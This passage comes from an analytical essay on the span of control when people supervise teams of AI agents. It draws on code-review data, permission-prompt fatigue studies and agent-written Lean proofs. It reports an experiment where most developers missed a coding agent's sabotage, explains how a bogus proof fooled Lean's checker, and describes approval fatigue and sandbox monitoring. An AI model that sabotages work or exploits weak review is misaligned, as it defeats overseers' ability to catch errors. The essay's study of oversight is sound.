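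Much of the agents' output is reasoning and commands that the developer may never need to see, and the finished code is easier to keep up with. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers who used Codex to build a codebase of about a million lines in five months, merging an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. That comes to about 670 lines per pull request. At 20 to 40 lines a minute, a speed Long and colleagues cite for a focused reader, each engineer could have read the day's code in one to two hours. Understanding it well enough to find mistakes would take longer, and the million-line total leaves out lines that later changes replaced.

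Even when a developer reviews only the finished code, faster agents don't necessarily allow a wider span. Suppose an agent works on a task for 20 minutes, and then the developer spends 8 minutes reviewing the result and 2 minutes briefing the agent on the next task. Fan-out is 20/10 + 1 = 3, and the developer gets through six tasks an hour. If a new model does the same work in 10 minutes, fan-out falls to 10/10 + 1 = 2. The developer still gets through six tasks an hour, because each one takes 10 minutes of the developer's time.

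| Change | Agent's time per task | Developer's time per task | Fan-out | Output per hour, in original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 min | 10 min | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Agents twice as fast | 10 min | 10 min | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Agents twice as fast, tasks twice as large | 20 min | 18 min | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Review twice as fast | 20 min | 6 min | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| Agents and review both twice as fast | 10 min | 6 min | 2.7 | 10.0 |

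The third row assumes that a task twice as large takes twice as long to review but the same time to brief. The last two rows have the same output, although one developer supervises 4.3 agents and the other only 2.7. A large number of agents may only mean that each one takes a long time, as with the slow robot that Olsen and Goodrich imagined.

In this example, output depends almost entirely on how much human time each task needs. Better agents can still widen the span if they do more between reviews without making each review much longer, or if tests and proof software do part of the checking. Fewer mistakes would also help if developers could tell which results needed less attention.

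### Code review as output grows

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 to 44 pull requests a month, and by the end the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

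| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests across the company | 1 (baseline) | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 (baseline) | 1.5 times as many |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, but mostly responded by approving more of them without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month. A person could manage far more than that, so the figure reflects how much time reviewers spared for the job rather than their capacity. An approval without comment may also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

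He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those written by AI took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging, though they needed no more rounds of review. Reverts, which undo merged changes, became slightly less common as a share of all pull requests. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results make a sudden drop in quality unlikely, but they would not show whether the code becomes harder to maintain over several years.

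The company reached its target even though human review did not keep up with the changes it merged. Conditions there were also unusually favorable to AI, since developers had no limits on AI spending and many projects were new. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022. In older repositories the increase was 12%, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI's three engineers had also started with no human-written code.

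Data from many companies look worse. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* compares low and high use of AI in two years of records from 22,000 developers. With high use, median review time was about five times as long, 31% more pull requests went through without any review, and bugs per developer rose by 54%. *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*, also from Faros, adds that pull requests waited more than two and a half times as long for a first review.

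Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits when companies worry about such problems. The rise in bugs partly reflects more work. Each developer also completed 66% more epics (large pieces of work made up of many tasks), so bugs per epic fell slightly. The rise in incidents (failures in software already in use) is harder to explain this way, because incidents per pull request more than tripled.

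Results from public projects on GitHub are mixed. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' pull requests are less likely than people's to get a review, although the gap has been shrinking, and the typical agent pull request merges faster than the typical human one. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours. With a wait that long, whether the agent took 10 or 20 minutes to write the code makes little difference to the total time.

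One proposed answer is to stop reviewing code by hand. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents now find so many defects that human review is no longer worth the time it takes, which it estimates at 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organizations. If output doubled and every change got the same attention as before, review would take 20–30% of their hours, which is manageable if agents write most of the code. If output grew tenfold, review would take 100–150%, so companies could no longer review everything the old way.

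Human reviewers also miss a lot. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their work. This weakens the case for relying on human review alone, but it doesn't show that AI reviewers would have caught the sabotage. The company that He and colleagues describe provides some evidence that automated review can work for ordinary changes, at least for a while.

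### How experienced users change their oversight

Coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate is not necessarily a mistake, since most commands are harmless, but users seem to think much more carefully about plans. A developer with several agents may do better to spend limited attention on plans than on each command.

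Attention also falls as requests accumulate. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a session in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Testers who saw it early blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most such requests with an automated check. Still, if fatigue depends on the total number of requests, a developer with five agents will reach the fiftieth request in about a fifth of the time it takes a developer with one.

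Experienced users seem less likely to approve each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier, finds that this share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

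These two changes are consistent if experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, as a manager might with a trusted subordinate. This lengthens neglect time, so one person can run more agents, but it depends on noticing trouble, and the interviewees often missed it when they had several sessions open. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Both figures describe individual sessions, so they don't show whether the same people supervise more agents at once.

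Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged oversight makes people worse at it. Someone who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice doing that work, and so becomes less able to recognize a mistake or take over. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from studies of writing and critical thinking, but two participants in the ParallelPilot trial had similar worries, and one reported "not thinking as hard" with the tool. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a developer who learned the job by writing code may be able to supervise more agents than one who learned it mainly by supervising them.

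## Large agent teams directed by one person

In August 2026 one researcher at Anthropic directed dozens of AI agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Most of the Microsoft developers who ran coding agents in parallel managed two to four. The researcher could direct so many more because a program checked every step of the proof, which left him very little to read.

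The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's AI model Claude, followed a simplified version of his argument, so they did not have to discover the main ideas. They had to formalize it, which means writing it in a language that a computer can check. They used Lean, which requires every step, however obvious, and the result was 13 million lines long.

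### How the agents divided the work

The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform the researcher, Tianyi Peng, had designed with colleagues at Columbia University.

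*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where agents split proofs into smaller tasks. The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. Suppose theorem A is too hard to prove in one go, but an agent can show that it follows from two simpler statements, B and C. When the agent submits that argument, B and C become new tasks that two other agents can work on at the same time. Proving both completes the proof of A. The platform keeps a graph of these links, which agents can search for open tasks.

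An agent working on B may use the statement of C but doesn't need to know how anyone will prove it. The platform therefore turns interlocking work into mostly separate work, the kind Graicunas exempted from his limit.

The separation leads to duplication and extra maintenance. In an assessment in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude estimated that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files duplicate material elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma (a minor theorem used to prove others) appears in more than 300 files. When a new version of Lean came out, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. These problems matter less for a proof that only has to be correct once than for software that people will maintain for years.

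The agents also shared a plan, reviewed one another's statements and handed tasks over. Their estimates of how long tasks would take were often far off. On the tenth day, one agent passed another a step labeled "weeks", and the second agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. A lemma labeled "days" turned out to depend on work the project had rated at months. A manager who had assigned all the work in advance would have had to keep reassigning it, whereas an agent on Prove2Me could take the next open task.

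### What reached the researcher

Peng's only mathematical input was occasional instructions about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". People wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem. "One researcher" is a slight simplification, because a small team started the run and a human reviewer commented on at least one part of the argument.

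The agents also sent written updates. On the last evening, a member of the team asked in a chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. An agent replied that the platform had checked each piece separately and that an independent check of the whole was still to come.

Nobody could have supervised this work by reading it. The agents proved almost two theorems a minute, day and night. A focused code reader covers 20 to 40 lines a minute, so reading all 13 million lines would take between two and a half and five years of full-time work.

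The main problem after the move to Prove2Me was that agents sometimes wrote false statements. Lean rejects faulty proofs but doesn't flag false statements, so an agent may waste days trying to prove one. Other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned through one case without calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. Two days earlier, the agents had found a false statement in one branch of the proof at about 10 a.m., corrected it, and finished the branch before 1 p.m.

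In Garicano's terms, the agents settled nearly all referrals among themselves. The share that reached a person was so small that the number of agents hardly affected the researcher's supervisory load.

### What a proof checker can and cannot settle

Human review becomes harder to keep up as agents write more code, but Lean can check another million lines without taking any more of a person's time. It also rejects a wrong proof whether the agent that wrote it was competent or careless.

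Prove2Me is an unusually good example of what Mintzberg describes, where standards for results replace direct supervision, because each proof passes or fails separately. By contrast, nobody could trace the late departures at American Airlines to one group.

But a proof checker can't verify that a statement means what people intended. Suppose someone mistypes Fermat's Last Theorem so that it covers only whole numbers n greater than 2 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so the statement is trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of it. Such mismatches are common. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the statements that AI had proved were faithful to the intended mathematics.

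In Prove2Me, people normally check a small core: the main theorem, the definitions it rests on and the milestones on the way to it. The person who proposes a project has to confirm each one individually. An agent that sees only the Lean code translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares this translation with the original. Nobody has to check the thousands of theorems in between, since they matter only if they help to prove the ones in the core.

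The Fermat project needed even less checking by people, because the final statement uses only basic arithmetic. A badly chosen definition of an advanced concept could have made the proof harder to finish but could not have changed what the final theorem means. The tool comparator confirmed that the statement matched one based on Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the proof and ran comparator himself.

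Checkers can also have bugs. A few days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which presents a tiny bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. The bogus proof used a function that gave two different answers to the same question, depending on how Lean ran it, and anything can be proved from such a contradiction. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions revealed the trick, because it contained an extra one. Anthropic's final build would have failed if its own proof had used any assumption beyond Lean's three standard ones, and a second, independently written checking program also accepted that proof. People still have to check the statement and the assumptions, but these take up a few lines rather than millions.

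### Axiom's larger project

In October 2026, Axiom Math published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

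*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematical work, so this was not a one-person project. Dividing the number of agents by the number of contributors would not give a span of control, because some contributors may have built the software without directing any agents. The staff also gave the agents an initial blueprint. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 small tasks. That comes to an average of more than 110,000 lines per task, so the tasks were small only relative to the whole proof.

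One likely reason for needing more people is that the published proof contained mistakes, whereas the Fermat agents followed an argument that mathematicians had trusted for thirty years. Most of the mistakes were trivial, but 34 were noteworthy. The worst was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a key claim in a 1986 proof turned out to be false. 虎嗅网 reports that the repair required a new theorem, developed with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. Even if people had to deal with all 34 mistakes, they would have faced fewer than three every two days, but a single problem of this kind can take an expert a long time.

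People also have more to check in Axiom's final statement. It refers to 16 infinite families of one type of group and 26 exceptional groups, and an error in any of their definitions would change the theorem.

### A search without a checker

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search took 21 hours, so if all the agents ran throughout, they did almost 20,000 hours of work.

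A program can confirm that a pattern occurs in a DNA database, but determining what the enzymes do takes experiments. Their function was still unknown in early October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), people do all the work in Anthropic's laboratory.

A program also could not settle whether the discovery was new. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The company said that its scientists had given only high-level direction. A complete record of their instructions might settle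 that point, but someone would still have to judge how much each instruction revealed.

More agents in a search like this produce more candidates, and each promising one needs an expert to compare it with earlier work and a laboratory to test it. The number of agents worth running therefore depends on how many candidates people can follow up, even if the agents need no attention while they search.

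### Agents launched and agents supervised

A person can launch far more agents than they can supervise. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that produced Anthropic's second formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. The team finished in 28.7 hours, and its proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

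| Project | Agents | Duration | Human direction | What settles whether the result is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | Dozens | 11 days | Occasional instructions from one researcher | Lean |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | None during the run | Lean |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | A staff of engineers and mathematicians | Lean |
| Enzyme search | About 950 | 21 hours | Disputed | Experts and experiments |

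The people who started the second run had a span of one, since only the lead agent reported directly to them. The lead had a span of 999. It was supposed to divide up the problem, assign the parts and answer questions about unclear tasks, but an equal split of its attention would have given each helper only 103 seconds in the entire run. The helpers could manage with so little because they also had a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work, and a program that graded their proofs.

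The second run was easier than the first in several ways. The agents had a newer model, a list of 59 intermediate statements to prove on the way to the theorem, and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. The software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, about one every hour and a half, each with encouragement to keep going.

A proof checker can't show whether an agent stayed within its limits, so other software supervised the agents' behavior. Each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access. An automated filter checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterward.

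Ordinary products use coordinating agents too. In Claude Science, a research tool that Anthropic sells, a scientist deals with one general agent that can start others. Like the extra supervisor at a growing fire, this agent keeps the person's span small, but the person then hears about the work secondhand. If the agent misunderstands the request, every agent below it may do the wrong work.

Agents may also work better in a clear hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a defined request and response. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody clearly in charge.

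### Experiments on team structure

In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) used research on human organizations to design teams of AI agents. Using the same model each time, they tested three arrangements on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions.

| Organization | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 8 | 35% |
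| A team of four | 13 | 57% |
| Phased organization | 18 | 78% |

Agents that work together tend to settle on one line of reasoning too early. In the phased organization, agents first explore alternatives, and then a team checks each promising answer.

With only 23 problems, a gap of five between two arrangements could easily be due to chance. The gap of ten between the first and the last is much harder to explain by chance.

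The experiment suggests how structure could affect a person's span, though it didn't measure anyone's. If every unsolved problem goes to a person, the phased organization refers five of the 23 problems and the independent agents refer fifteen. By Garicano's formula, the same person could then support three times as many problems with the phased organization, provided each referral takes equally long and the agents know when they have failed.

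No single structure was always best. In another test, ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement depended on the task, and choosing it gained up to 13 percentage points. This agrees with Woodward's view that the best organization depends on the work. Lattimer and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and others on scaling agent systems as evidence that simple changes in organization can help a great deal, make no difference or do serious harm.

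*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) presents an economic model in which a designer chooses the number of agents and their rewards but cannot see how much effort each agent makes. When conditions change, for example because coordination gets harder or results become less predictable, the best number of agents changes but the best reward does not. This still holds when the designer adds a supervising agent, which can measure the others' performance more accurately by making more effort. If agents differ in quality, the designer should pair the best supervisors with the best workers.

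The model supports changing a team's size as conditions change instead of looking for one correct number, but Ray did not test it on real agents. It also treats agents as self-interested workers who respond to rewards and penalties. The Fermat agents needed tasks they could work on separately and a way to check the results, neither of which depends on rewards or penalties.

### When every agent makes the same mistake

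Ray's basic model assumes identical agents. Real teams often come close to this, because all their agents are copies of one AI model. Lattimer and colleagues warn that such copies, and even agents that run on closely related models, often make mistakes in the same places, so their judgments are less independent than those of a human team. Agents also often accept false claims.

Extra reviewers are less useful than they seem when they are copies of the same agent, because copies can share blind spots. Suppose one agent misses 20% of errors. Three agents that missed errors independently would together miss only 0.8%. But if half of the errors each agent misses, or 10% of all errors, lie in a blind spot that every copy shares, then three reviewers, or even a hundred, would together miss about 10%.

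Copies don't always agree, though. In the first Fermat run, one Claude agent caught the false lemma that another had approved, because it did the calculation instead of relying on an argument. Reviewers that use different methods, or models from different companies, may therefore be more useful than additional copies that work the same way. A proof checker helps even more, since it doesn't share the model's habits of reasoning.

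Shared errors can also make many agents need a person's attention at once, much as a power cut could leave hundreds of driverless cars needing help together. If 200 agents misread the same instruction, all 200 may need correcting. But a person who recognizes the common cause can correct the instruction once and send it to every agent, which is much quicker than dealing with each agent separately.
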